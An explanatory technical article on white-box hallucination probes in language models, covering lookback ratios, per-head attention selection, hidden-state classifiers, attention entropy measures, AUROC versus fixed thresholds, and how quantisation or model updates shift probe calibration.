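# White-box hallucination probes: attention, hidden-state and entropy signals, and their reliability when models are quantised or redesigned

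## What the probes detect and which parts of a model they read

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Some of that text is false or unsupported by the documents a user supplied. Researchers call this hallucination, though they disagree about what the word should cover. A white-box hallucination probe is a small classifier or scoring rule that uses the model's internal numbers, not only its text, to score how likely an answer is to be a hallucination.

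Probes are attractive mainly because they add little computation, since they reuse numbers that the model computes anyway. The alternative is to split an answer into claims and look each one up. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) note in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* that a single sentence can yield tens of claims, each requiring several searches. However, a probe needs access to the model's internal numbers, which outside users of commercial models rarely have.

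### One token's path through the model

Suppose a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, has produced "The 2024 Olympics took place in" and must predict the next token. It computes the prediction at the position of the last token, "in". The computation there starts with a vector that represents the token, typically a few thousand numbers long, and each layer then adds to it. The running sum is the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the full arithmetic.

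Each layer has an attention module and a feed-forward module, and modern designs normalise the vector before each one. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 and many later models use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. A learned factor then rescales each coordinate.

The attention module consists of many attention heads working side by side. A head multiplies the vector for "in" by a learned matrix to get a query, q, and multiplies the vector of every token so far (including "in" itself) by another matrix to get a key, k, for each. The weight that the head at position i gives to token j is

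aᵢⱼ = softmax(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d),

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. Softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the total over all tokens j, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

These weights set only the proportions in which a head mixes information from the tokens. The information itself is in the value vectors, which are computed with another learned matrix. The head sums the value vectors in proportion to the weights, then multiplies the sum by an output matrix to return it to the width of the residual stream. If a token's value vector is very small, a head can give that token a large weight and still pass on almost nothing from it. This is a reason for some caution about any probe that reads attention weights alone.

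The outputs of all the heads go into the residual stream by plain addition. The feed-forward module then takes the updated vector, multiplies it by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream as well. With x for the vector that enters the layer, and leaving out the normalisation:

x′ = x + (sum of head outputs)

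x″ = x′ + feed-forward(x′)

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into logits, one number for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the model samples the next token from them.

A probe can read this path at almost any point, so "the hidden state at layer 20" can refer to more than one vector. *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?* (2026) uses "residual stream" for the sum after normalisation, whereas Ferrando and colleagues use it for the raw sum. Normalisation removes most of the information about the vector's overall length, so a score based on length depends on which of the two the probe reads.

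### Ungrounded answers, factual errors and memorised content

"Hallucination detector" can refer to tools that detect quite different things. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a hallucination benchmark, gives examples about the Olympics that distinguish these targets well.

- An **ungrounded answer** is one that the supplied source text does not support. A user supplies a document in which the 2024 Games took place on Mars, asks where they took place according to the document, and the model outputs "Paris".
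- A **factual error** is an answer that is false about the world, with or without a source text. The model names Cape Town, which has never hosted the Games, as the site of the most recent Summer Olympics.
- **Memorised content** is content that the model reproduces or recalls from its training data. A model whose training data end in September 2023 gives Tokyo as the latest host.

"Paris" is true and presumably comes from training data, but it is ungrounded. If the model had output "Mars", its answer would have been grounded but false. "Tokyo" is recalled accurately but was out of date by the time Bang and colleagues wrote.

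Claims that are true but ungrounded can be common. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, studied systems that retrieve passages and add them to the prompt. Of the claims that a small Llama model made in long answers, 91.0% were true and 62.6% had no support in the passages, so at least 53.6% were both true and unsupported. The prompt asked the model to draw equally on the passages and its own knowledge, so the overlap reflects that instruction more than a natural rate. Even so, a perfect detector of ungrounded claims would have flagged true claims that made up more than half of the total.

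Researchers disagree about which of these to call hallucination. Fadeeva and colleagues want the term to mean factual inaccuracy, while Bang and colleagues want it to mean inconsistency with the input or the training data. Under Bang and colleagues' definition, "Paris" is a hallucination in the Mars case and "Tokyo" is not.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) formalise two of the competing criteria in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. Under the support criterion, an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. Under the factual criterion, it is a hallucination only if it contains a claim that contradicts the reference, or one that is specific and untrue. A correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference is therefore a hallucination under the support criterion but not the factual one.

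They then had language models label answers to quiz-style questions, using a short answer key as the reference, and compared the labels with a human annotator's judgements of factual correctness. The annotator judged 147 of 300 answers from Mistral-7B correct. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 marked 144 of those 147 as hallucinations when prompted with the support criterion, and 40 when prompted with the factual criterion. Under the support prompt, 297 of the 300 answers were labelled hallucinations, so a probe fitted on those labels would have had almost no examples of non-hallucinated answers.

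### How researchers fit a probe

The method of Obeso and colleagues is worth following in detail because researchers building other probes make different choices at each step.

The researchers gave a model thousands of prompts that call for long, fact-heavy responses, such as biographies, legal cases and requests for citations. Claude 4 Sonnet with web search then picked out the entities in each response (names, dates, citations and the like) and labelled each as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. Anything other than "supported" counted as hallucinated, so the target is factual error. The labels are noisy. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50. In a test with 904 planted errors, the labelling procedure caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities.

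Next comes the choice of where to read. By default they took the hidden state about 95% of the way up the stack, which is layer 30 in a model with 32, at every token of the response. The probe itself is one line:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a vector of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A weighted sum of 0 gives p = 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives 0.88. Fitting the probe means finding the w and b that move p towards 1 on hallucinated entities and towards 0 elsewhere. This is ordinary logistic regression with some adjustments. One adjustment is for spans such as "born in 2002", where perhaps only the last digits are wrong. Part of the training objective uses only the highest-scoring token in each span, and that token's score is also the score for the whole entity.

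van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, uses the same logistic formula on different numbers. The input is one value per attention head, measuring how far the head's weights depart from an even spread, averaged over the answer's tokens. A penalty on large weights sets many of them to zero, so the probe relies on a subset of heads. Its score runs the other way, with high values for answers likely to be correct.

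Both probes need a threshold before they can flag an answer. A common way to set one is to score a batch of answers known to be correct and choose a value that only, say, 1% of them reach. The system then flags every answer that scores at or above that value.

### Detectors with and without labels or internal access

Some scores, such as perplexity, can be computed without labelling any answers true or false. Perplexity measures how improbable the model's tokens were under its own output probabilities. A supervised probe, like the one Obeso and colleagues built, needs hundreds or thousands of labelled examples, and any flaws in those examples carry over to the probe.

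Detectors also differ in the access they require. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 detectors on 17 datasets, sorts them into black-box methods, which use only the output text; gray-box methods, which also use output probabilities; and white-box methods, which read hidden states or attention. SelfCheckGPT is a black-box method that samples several answers to the same question and checks whether they support each other. Detectors with different access can measure similar things. EigenScore is white-box because it reads hidden states, but it only measures how consistent those states are across sampled answers and needs no labels.

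### AUROC and the fixed threshold

Researchers mostly compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen hallucinated answer above a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

If three hallucinated answers have scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and three correct ones have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, there are nine pairs of one hallucinated and one correct answer. The hallucinated answer has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

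Access to a model's internals does not always improve hallucination detection. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, Li and colleagues found average AUROCs of 0.665 for gray-box methods, 0.661 for black-box and 0.659 for white-box. White-box methods varied widely, however. On question answering with an 8-billion-parameter Llama, SAPLMA, a supervised classifier on hidden states, scored 0.81 and EigenScore 0.62, compared with 0.76 for perplexity. Labels probably explain much of the gap between SAPLMA and EigenScore but not all of it, since MIND, which trains on hidden states without supervision, scored 0.78.

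AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.65, the probe flags two hallucinations and no correct answers among the six above. If a change to the model raises every score by 0.1, the order stays the same and AUROC is still 0.89. But the correct answer that scored 0.6 now scores 0.7, so the probe wrongly flags one of the three correct answers.

Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, ran a larger version of this exercise on constructed data. A uniform shift in the scores left AUROC unchanged, but accuracy at the old threshold fell from 0.735 to 0.550. Because the scores were constructed, this result shows only that the failure is possible.

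Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found that updating a model can change a probe's false-alarm rate substantially while barely changing its AUROC, though their probes flag harmful prompts, not hallucinations. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the model without changing the probe or threshold. Across 18 comparisons, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell to half or less in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any comparison.

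A frozen probe is one that is fitted on one version of a model and applied unchanged to another, as in that experiment. Quantisation also changes the model that a probe reads. It stores the model's weights, and sometimes the activations it computes while running, with fewer bits per number. This introduces rounding error, which carries through the layers into the attention weights and hidden states that the probe uses. Varshney notes that builders calibrate probes on full-precision weights while 4-bit serving is standard, so a frozen probe in everyday use may well be reading a rounded copy of the model it was fitted on.

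## Attention heads: how much an answer draws on the source text

When a user supplies a document, the document and the model's answer form one sequence of tokens. For each token the model produces, a head's source attention is the share of its attention weight that falls on the document. Attention-based probes are based on the assumption that this share is lower when the model produces something the document does not support.

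Each head gives one such share per token, so Llama-2-7B, with 32 layers of 32 heads, gives 1,024. The heads behave very differently from one another. Much of the work in building such a probe is deciding which heads to count and whether a high share in each indicates hallucination or its absence.

### The lookback ratio

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, built an early and much-copied version. For each head, they take the average weight per source token, A(source), and the average weight per token that the model has generated so far, A(new). The lookback ratio is

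ratio = A(source) / (A(source) + A(new)).

A high ratio means that the head attends mostly to the source, and a low one means that it attends mostly to the model's own output. The direction is easy to get wrong, and *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2026) reverses it, describing the ratio as attention to the answer relative to the prompt.

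Suppose the source has 100 tokens, the model has generated 10, and a head puts 0.6 of its attention weight on the source and 0.4 on the answer so far. The average weight is 0.006 per source token and 0.04 per answer token, so the ratio is 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.04), or 0.13. A head that spread its weight evenly over all 110 tokens would have a ratio of 0.5. The ratio is low even though most of the weight is on the source. The ratio also depends on the length of the answer. If the head still splits its weight 0.6 to 0.4 once the answer has reached 50 tokens, the ratio rises to 0.43.

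Chuang and colleagues score a span of the answer by averaging each head's ratio over it and feeding all 1,024 averages into a logistic regression. They fitted the regression on Llama-2-7B's answers to 2,655 questions and its summaries of 1,000 news articles, in which GPT-4o had marked the unsupported spans. AUROC was 0.853 when they fitted the probe on questions and tested it on summaries, and 0.820 in the other direction. A probe on the hidden states of layer 28 did about equally well, scoring 0.836 and 0.847 on the same two tests.

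Those scores were measured on answers in which the start and end of each hallucinated span had already been marked, but no such marks exist when a probe is in use. When the researchers instead cut the answers into fixed chunks of eight tokens, the lookback probe's AUROC across tasks fell to 0.66 and the hidden-state probe's fell below 0.60. Within a single task, the hidden-state probe did better on these chunks, scoring 0.973 on question answering against the lookback probe's 0.871.

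Ogasa and Arase (2025), in *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, got much worse results from the lookback ratio on RAGTruth, a benchmark of 18,000 answers from six models with the hallucinated spans marked. They measured F1, which combines the share of flagged tokens that are hallucinated with the share of hallucinated tokens that the probe flags. With eight-token chunks, F1 was 20.5 out of 100 on question answering, 0.6 on descriptions of structured data and 0 on summaries. Hallucinated tokens are rare in this data, and the classifier had learned to label almost every token as not hallucinated. The problem is mostly the threshold. At the default setting the probe caught no hallucinations in the summaries, but it could still have ranked hallucinated tokens above others reasonably well, so the result does not directly contradict the AUROCs above.

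Averaging over a span also discards how attention changes from one token to the next. *Detecting Contextual Hallucinations in Large Language Models with Frequency-Aware Attention* addresses this by treating the weights as a signal over time and extracting the rapid local changes.

### Why averaging over heads hides the signal

It would be simpler to average source attention over all the heads and skip the regression. This tends to work badly, for two reasons.

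Averaging across heads can hide differences that individual heads show. In the lookback probe, more attention to the source counted towards "supported" for heads with positive coefficients and against it for heads with negative ones. Suppose that head A has a ratio of 0.6 and head B 0.2 in supported answers, and that both have 0.4 in hallucinated answers. Each head separates the two kinds of answer perfectly, but their average is 0.4 in both cases. Chuang and colleagues refitted the probe on subsets of heads to see whether both positive and negative heads mattered. On summaries, the 100 heads with the most positive coefficients gave an AUROC of 0.754, the 100 most negative gave 0.744, and the 100 largest of either sign gave 0.828. The researchers conjecture that the negative heads keep the answer consistent with itself. However, a negative coefficient in a regression with 1,024 correlated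 inputs can also be a correction for another head, so the coefficients alone do not prove that those heads attend less to the source in supported answers.

The other reason is that averaging over a layer dilutes the signal from a single head. Vazhentsev and colleagues give the example of Llama-3.1 8B wrongly answering "falcon" when asked what Henry VIII holds in a portrait. One head in layer 29 gave fairly high weight to the immediately preceding token up to that point in the answer, but the weight dropped sharply at "falcon". Most of the other heads gave the preceding token little weight all along. If one head out of 32 drops from 0.6 to 0.2, the layer's average falls by only 0.0125. When the researchers compared correct and incorrect answers to TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, the difference was clear in the selected head and mostly vanished in the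 average.

### Picking out a few heads

Vazhentsev and colleagues call such heads uncertainty-aware, and their method, RAUQ, finds them without labels. In each layer it takes the head with the highest average attention to the preceding token over the whole answer. It then computes a confidence for each token i:

cᵢ = α · sᵢ + (1 − α) · aᵢ · cᵢ₋₁

Here sᵢ is by default the probability the model gave the token, aᵢ is the selected head's weight on the preceding token, and α sets the balance. With α = 0.2, a token probability of 0.9 and a previous confidence of 0.9, a weight of 0.8 gives a confidence of 0.76. If the weight falls to 0.2, the confidence falls to 0.32, though the token probability has not changed. The answer's uncertainty is the average negative logarithm of these confidences, taken from whichever of the middle layers gives the highest value.

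This score uses attention to the preceding token, which is nearly always part of the answer, and the method works on questions with no source text, so it does not measure grounding. It is relevant here because the researchers separately measured how much the choice of head matters. They started from Attention Score, an earlier method that uses all heads, and evaluated it by how much the quality of the remaining answers improves when a system rejects the most uncertain ones. On Llama-3.1 8B, the average over twelve datasets was 0.069. Ignoring the prompt tokens raised it to 0.101, and selecting heads raised it to 0.144. Full RAUQ scored 0.413. Selecting heads helped, but most of the gain came with the token probabilities and the recurrent formula. For instruction-tuned models, which most people use, the researchers set α to 0.9, and attention then contributes rather little.

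Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, measure the link between prompt and answer. Their method, TOHA, treats tokens as points and sets the distance between two tokens to 1 minus the attention weight between them. It then sets the distances between prompt tokens to zero and connects every answer token to the prompt, directly or through other answer tokens, using the links with the smallest total length. That total is the topological divergence.

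If the first token of a two-token answer gives a prompt token a weight of 0.6, its link to that token has length 0.4. If the second token gives the prompt almost no weight but gives the first answer token 0.7, it links to that answer token with length 0.3. The divergence is the sum of these lengths, 0.7, or 0.35 per token. If the first token's highest weight on any prompt token had been 0.2, its link would have been 0.8 and the divergence 1.1. A larger divergence means that the answer draws less on the prompt.

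The researchers rank heads by how much larger the divergence is on hallucinated answers than on supported ones, and average the score over at most ten of them. They call the method training-free, but the ranking needs labelled examples. About 50 are enough, and even a single head gives strong results. In Mistral-7B, the same four heads separated hallucinated answers from supported ones well on all three datasets compared. AUROC on that model ranged from 0.96 and 0.89 on two sets of reading-comprehension questions to 0.66 and 0.60 on two sets of summaries.

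Many of the selected heads are copying heads, which repeat earlier text. In hallucinated answers, they often put a large weight on the first token of the sequence, which commonly attracts attention despite carrying little meaning. This is awkward for the score because, if the first token counts as part of the prompt, strong attention to it makes a short link and so lowers the divergence. Attention to the prompt can therefore be high even when little of it goes to meaningful content.

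The choice of heads does not carry over from one model to the next. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) compared Llama-2-7B with Mistral-7B, which have the same number of layers and heads. For the same hallucinated token, the lookback values at matching positions had a correlation of 0.04. When they fitted a lookback probe on five models and tested it on a sixth, AUROC averaged 0.515, barely better than guessing. Chuang and colleagues had more success moving their probe from the 7-billion to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, but only after fitting a regression that mapped the larger model's heads to the smaller one's. AUROC on questions was still only 0.806, against 0.933 for a probe fitted on the larger model itself.

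### Eighteen signals from a separate reader

The probes so far mostly use numbers from the model that wrote the answer. Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, use a separate open model as a reader. It processes the source, the question and the finished answer in one pass, and the probe uses the reader's internal numbers. This makes it possible to check answers from closed models, and offers a way around the problem that heads differ between models. Source attention then reflects how the answer relates to the source when the reader processes them, so it cannot show where the original model's attention went as it wrote.

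Each answer yields eighteen signals. Some are a single number and others are one number per layer or per head.

| Signals | What they measure | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 12, 16, 17, 18 | Source attention for every head; its mean over a seven-layer window; its minimum, variance and slope over the answer's tokens | Attention weights |
| 3, 14 | Attention entropy (how evenly a head spreads its weight); source attention divided by entropy | Attention weights |
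| 1, 11, 15 | Length of the residual-stream vector in each layer; its mean over the window; its slope across layers | Hidden states |
| 4 | Length of the feed-forward output in each layer | Feed-forward modules |
| 7 | Three combinations of source attention and feed-forward length | Attention and feed-forward modules |
| 5, 13 | Predictions decoded from intermediate layers; their slope over the last eight layers | Hidden states |
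| 6 | Perplexity of the answer | Output probabilities |
| 8 | Score from HHEM-2.1, a hallucination classifier made by the company Vectara | A different model |
| 9, 10 | Length of the answer relative to the source; word overlap with the source | The text alone |

Signals 8, 9 and 10 come from outside the reader. Signal 8 matters most here because HHEM is already a complete hallucination detector. The reported scores are for all the signals together, so they do not show how well the reader's internal signals would do without HHEM.

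Per-head source attention accounts for about half of the feature importance in a random forest, one of the classifiers that the researchers combine. Together with attention entropy, it accounts for more than 88% in every reader. These shares are weaker evidence for attention than they seem, because the two signals also supply most of the classifier's input. Each gives one number per head, so given the layer and head counts of the seven readers, they make up 85% to 96% of the input numbers. Source attention alone makes up 42% to 48%. A random forest adds up importance over all the numbers in a group, so source attention would get close to half even if its numbers were no more useful than any others.

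The researchers also define a single score, Attention Head Importance, that weights the heads by how well they separate the two classes:

AHI = sign · Σ wₗₕ · Sₗₕ, with wₗₕ proportional to |μ⁰ₗₕ − μ¹ₗₕ| / σₗₕ

Sₗₕ is the source attention of head h in layer l. The two μ terms are its averages over faithful and hallucinated answers in the RAGTruth training data, and σ is its standard deviation. A head that averages 0.60 on faithful answers and 0.40 on hallucinated ones, with a standard deviation of 0.10, gets a weight of 2. One that averages 0.31 and 0.30 with the same deviation gets 0.1. The absolute value removes information about which kind of answer has the higher average for each head, and all heads share one overall sign. As written, the formula therefore handles dilution but not heads whose differences have opposite signs.

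Singh and colleagues report that AHI beats the plain average of source attention by 0.43 to 0.52 in AUROC. Because AUROC cannot exceed 1, a gain of 0.52 means that the plain average scored below 0.5, where a score still carries information but in reverse. This would be expected if more source attention goes with faithful answers and nobody flips the sign. AHI includes a sign and the plain average apparently does not, so much of the gain could come from the flip, and the gain is weak evidence of how much the weighting helps.

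The final classifier combines four standard methods. The researchers trained one version on 72,135 examples from five datasets and another on RAGTruth alone. They tried seven readers, then applied the five-dataset version to LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark not used in training. A signal "reverses" when values associated with hallucinated answers in the original data are associated with faithful answers in the new data.

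| Reader | AUROC on RAGTruth (best version) | AUROC on LLM-AggreFact (general version) | Signals that reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.825 | 0.743 | 8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.819 | 0.751 | 6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.814 | 0.741 | 8 |
| LLaMA-3-3B | 0.824 | 0.733 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.835 | 0.756 | 9 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.819 | 0.751 | 9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.837 | 0.768 | 6 |

On RAGTruth the readers' scores are within 0.023 of each other, although the largest reader has eighteen times as many parameters as the smallest. Singh and colleagues emphasise that the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA beat the 8-billion one, but a gap of 0.005 is too small to draw conclusions from. A small reader does seem to do nearly as well as a large one on this benchmark. The researchers also report scores for each of the six models that wrote the RAGTruth answers. But their processed data had no record of which model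 wrote which answer, and the groups are synthetic, so those scores are not evidence that the probe works equally well on every model's output.

The best layer for measuring attention to the source text varied with the task. For question answering, it was between 67% and 86% of the way through the model's layers in the five cases reported. For summaries, it was 16% of the way through in the larger LLaMA model and 64% in the smaller one.

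On LLM-AggreFact, six to nine signals reversed direction, depending on the reader. The researchers attribute this to document length, because they had cut sources to 1,200 characters in training, while those in the new benchmark average around 3,000. Feed-forward length and word overlap reversed in every reader, whereas AHI kept its direction. Document length readily explains the reversal in word overlap, since a longer source changes the overlap whether or not the answer is faithful. For the other signals, this explanation is plausible but untested, because the new benchmark also differs in its tasks and in the models that wrote the answers. The number of reversals also predicts the loss of performance less closely than the researchers suggest, since Qwen2.5-7B had nine and still got the second-best score.

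The cut at 1,200 characters also raises doubt about the RAGTruth scores. Ogasa and Arase count an average of 400 to 788 tokens of context per RAGTruth answer, depending on the task, which is 1,600 characters or more at roughly four characters a token. The reader therefore probably never received much of the text that could support a faithful answer, and some of the probe's success must come from cues other than a comparison with the full source.

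### What a head writes

All these scores use attention weights, which show where a head attends but not how much it passes on from each token, because value vectors differ in size.

The simplest correction is to multiply each weight by the length of the vector that the head would pass on from that token. Ogasa and Arase tested this in a probe that uses attention among the answer's own tokens. The correction changed F1 from 56.3 to 55.6 on question answering, from 55.3 to 55.2 on structured data and from 42.7 to 44.5 on summaries. So it made little difference, at least in a probe with a trained classifier, which can learn to discount uninformative heads.

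Probes can also read a head's output directly. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They ran 5,918 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA through LLaMA-7B and recorded every head's output vector at the last token. They then fitted one linear probe per head to separate true answers from false ones. For many heads, the probe did no better than chance. The best one, on the 18th head of the 14th layer, classified 83.3% of the validation pairs correctly. That figure may be somewhat too high, because the researchers split the pairs at random, so different answers to the same question could appear in both the training and validation sets.

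Their main purpose was to change the model's answers. During generation, they shifted the outputs of the best heads in the direction associated with truth, and Alpaca, an instruction-tuned LLaMA, gave truthful answers 65.1% of the time, up from 32.5%. This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy alone because it shows that the directions affect the model's output. However, TruthfulQA supplies no source text, so these probes detect factual errors rather than answers unsupported by a source. *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* (2024) later replaced the linear probes with small neural networks and used several of the final tokens instead of one.

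Two later methods relate the answer to the content of the source text. *FACTUM* (2026), which deals with made-up citations, averages the final-layer hidden states of the context tokens, weighted by a head's attention. It then measures the cosine similarity between that average and the citation token's hidden state. A head that attends strongly to an irrelevant passage would have high source attention but, ideally, low similarity. The head does not move these final-layer vectors themselves, so the score describes the content at the attended positions and only indirectly what the head writes. *TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) goes further by dividing the probability of each generated token among seven contributors, including the retrieved context, the query, earlier output and the feed-forward modules.

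### Attending to a source and using it

To test whether a model's answer depends on a passage it attends to, one can remove the passage and measure how much less likely the same answer becomes. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) blocked random halves of the source, recorded the probability of the model's original answer each time, and tested whether attention weights could predict the effect.

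Attention averaged over all heads detects hallucinations reasonably well for some models but poorly for others, including Phi-3.5-mini. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini read a report of an American football game and answered that Neil Rackers' shortest field goal was 21 yards. Average attention was highest on a seemingly arbitrary token, but one head in layer 19 gave high weights to 27, 21 and 25, the lengths of his three field goals.

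The researchers then fitted one coefficient per head, so that a passage's score is

score(passage) = Σ θₗₕ · (weight of head h in layer l on the passage),

with each θ chosen to predict the effects of removal. They used 2,000 training examples with 32 removals each. The resulting scores predicted the effects on new examples about as well as methods that run many removals for every answer. Coefficients learned on a general dataset worked nearly as well as those learned on the task itself. So attention weights do contain information about what a model uses, but only once someone has worked out, for that model, which heads to trust. A plain source-attention score with no such calibration is weak evidence that the model used the source. The lookback probe is in a better position, since it also learns a coefficient for each head, but it learns them from hallucination labels and never tests dependence.

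Even a perfect measure of how much an answer uses the source would not show whether the source supports it. If Phi-3.5-mini had answered 25 yards, it would presumably have attended to the same sentence, and deleting that sentence would have made the wrong answer less likely too. Source attention is better at catching answers that ignore the document than answers that misread it. A measure of use can also make a supported answer look unsupported. If a document says the 2024 Olympics took place in Paris and the model could recall this from training, deleting the document may barely change the answer's probability.

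## Attention entropy and attention sinks

Unlike source attention, attention entropy does not depend on which tokens receive a head's weight. It measures only how evenly the head spreads that weight. For weights p₁ to pₙ on n tokens, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. A head with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 has an entropy of about 0.94 nats, with 0.25 from the first token and 0.23 from each of the others. Four equal weights give 1.39 nats (the logarithm of 4), the maximum for four tokens. A head that puts all its weight on one token has an entropy of 0.

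The probe by van Dijk, which measures how far each head departs from an even spread, uses the same quantity the other way round. It computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the head's weights and a uniform distribution that gives every token 1/n:

D = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / (1/n)) = Σ pᵢ log pᵢ + log n = log n − H.

The middle step works because the weights add up to 1. In the example, D is 1.39 − 0.94, or 0.45. A high divergence means concentrated attention.

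### Why the length of the text matters

The maximum entropy is 2.30 for 10 tokens and 6.91 for 1,000, so longer texts tend to give higher values. Using the divergence, log n − H, does not remove the effect of length. Suppose a head always puts half its weight on one token and spreads the other half evenly over the rest. Although the head follows the same rule at every length, its entropy rises from 1.84 with 11 tokens to 4.15 with 1,001, so by this measure it has become more diffuse. Its divergence also rises, from 0.55 to 2.76, which would mean it has become more concentrated.

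This is a practical problem because hallucinated answers tend to be longer than correct ones. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that answer length alone often detects hallucinations as well as more elaborate methods do. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), the hallucination rate of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 0.27 in the shortest fifth of answers to 0.85 in the longest. Within each fifth, length had an average AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.57. Comparing answers of similar length therefore removes most of the effect of length, and an entropy score that still works in such a comparison must be detecting something other than length. The papers on the four entropy methods below do not report a comparison of this kind.

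### What entropy has detected

Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, tested the simplest version of the attention-entropy signal. It averages the entropy at the last token of the answer over all the heads in a layer and counts high values as a sign of hallucination. The models read a prompt followed by a true or hallucinated answer from a benchmark, rather than writing their own answers, with up to 400 items per dataset. The table shows AUROC for the best of three layers (first, middle and last).

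| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval-QA (questions with an evidence passage) | 0.941 | 0.902 | 0.866 |
| FEVER (claims about facts in Wikipedia) | 0.686 | 0.580 | 0.609 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.603 | 0.581 | 0.489 |
| Synthetic statements (capitals, chemical symbols and so on) | 0.639 | 0.774 | 0.683 |

On HaluEval, the first layer scored best for every model. Choosing the best of three layers after seeing the scores slightly inflates the results, but Qwen still scored below chance on TruthfulQA.

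Aiersilan's explanation is that only HaluEval puts evidence in the prompt, so the heads can concentrate their attention on it when the answer is supported. This is plausible, but the first layer is an odd place to find such an effect. Attention has not yet mixed information between tokens at that point, so the queries and keys reflect little more than each token's identity and position. A first-layer head can attend to an earlier copy of the answer's last token, but it cannot determine whether the passage supports the claim.

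True answers that quote the passage would produce such copies. Length or final punctuation could also separate the true answers from the hallucinated ones, and *The Illusion of Progress* found that hallucinated answers are longer on HaluEval too. Supplied answers carry this kind of risk in general. *PARALLAX* (2026) found that some detectors with high scores on such answers fell to near chance once the researchers removed artefacts of how the benchmark was built.

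van Dijk's probe keeps the heads separate and scores answers that the models wrote themselves. Across three small models, AUROC was 0.89 to 0.91 on TruthfulQA, about 0.84 on the quiz questions of TriviaQA, and 0.78 to 0.80 on HotpotQA, where questions require combining several passages. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, it ranged from 0.77 to 0.95.

When van Dijk removed the 50 heads with the largest coefficients, AUROC on TriviaQA did not fall, so many heads carry overlapping information. Van Dijk also measured divergence on the prompt alone, before the model had produced any answer, and still got an AUROC of 0.767, compared with 0.871 on the answer. Part of the signal must therefore reflect which questions are hard for the model rather than what the answer contains.

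van Dijk also checked length on its own. It had an AUROC of 0.36 for predicting correct answers, which is 0.64 for predicting wrong ones. This is well below the probe's 0.835, but it is too high to rule out that length contributes.

Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, use a different entropy. Their method, HeadEntropy, starts from the 2-Rényi entropy, H₂ = −log Σ pᵢ², and computes for each head

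1 − exp(−H₂) = 1 − Σ pᵢ².

The measure is 1 − Σ pᵢ², where pᵢ is the attention weight on token i. Weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.48, and four equal weights give 0.75. The researchers chose this measure because it equals the trace of the softmax Jacobian, which is the sum of the rates pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) at which each token's weight changes with its own raw score. A head with all its weight on one token gets 0, so a small change in the raw scores barely changes its weights.

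They hypothesise that training settles the attention patterns behind well-learned facts, so diffuse and easily moved heads indicate an answer with little basis in the training data. They tested this on five training checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, using 1,000 TriviaQA questions. When a question's correct answer became much more probable between two checkpoints, their 0-to-1 score fell by about 0.0035 more than it did for other questions. This difference is statistically clear but tiny.

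HeadEntropy depends much less on sequence length than ordinary entropy does, which is a practical advantage. For the head that always puts half its weight on one token, HeadEntropy is 0.725 with 11 tokens and 0.750 with 1,001.

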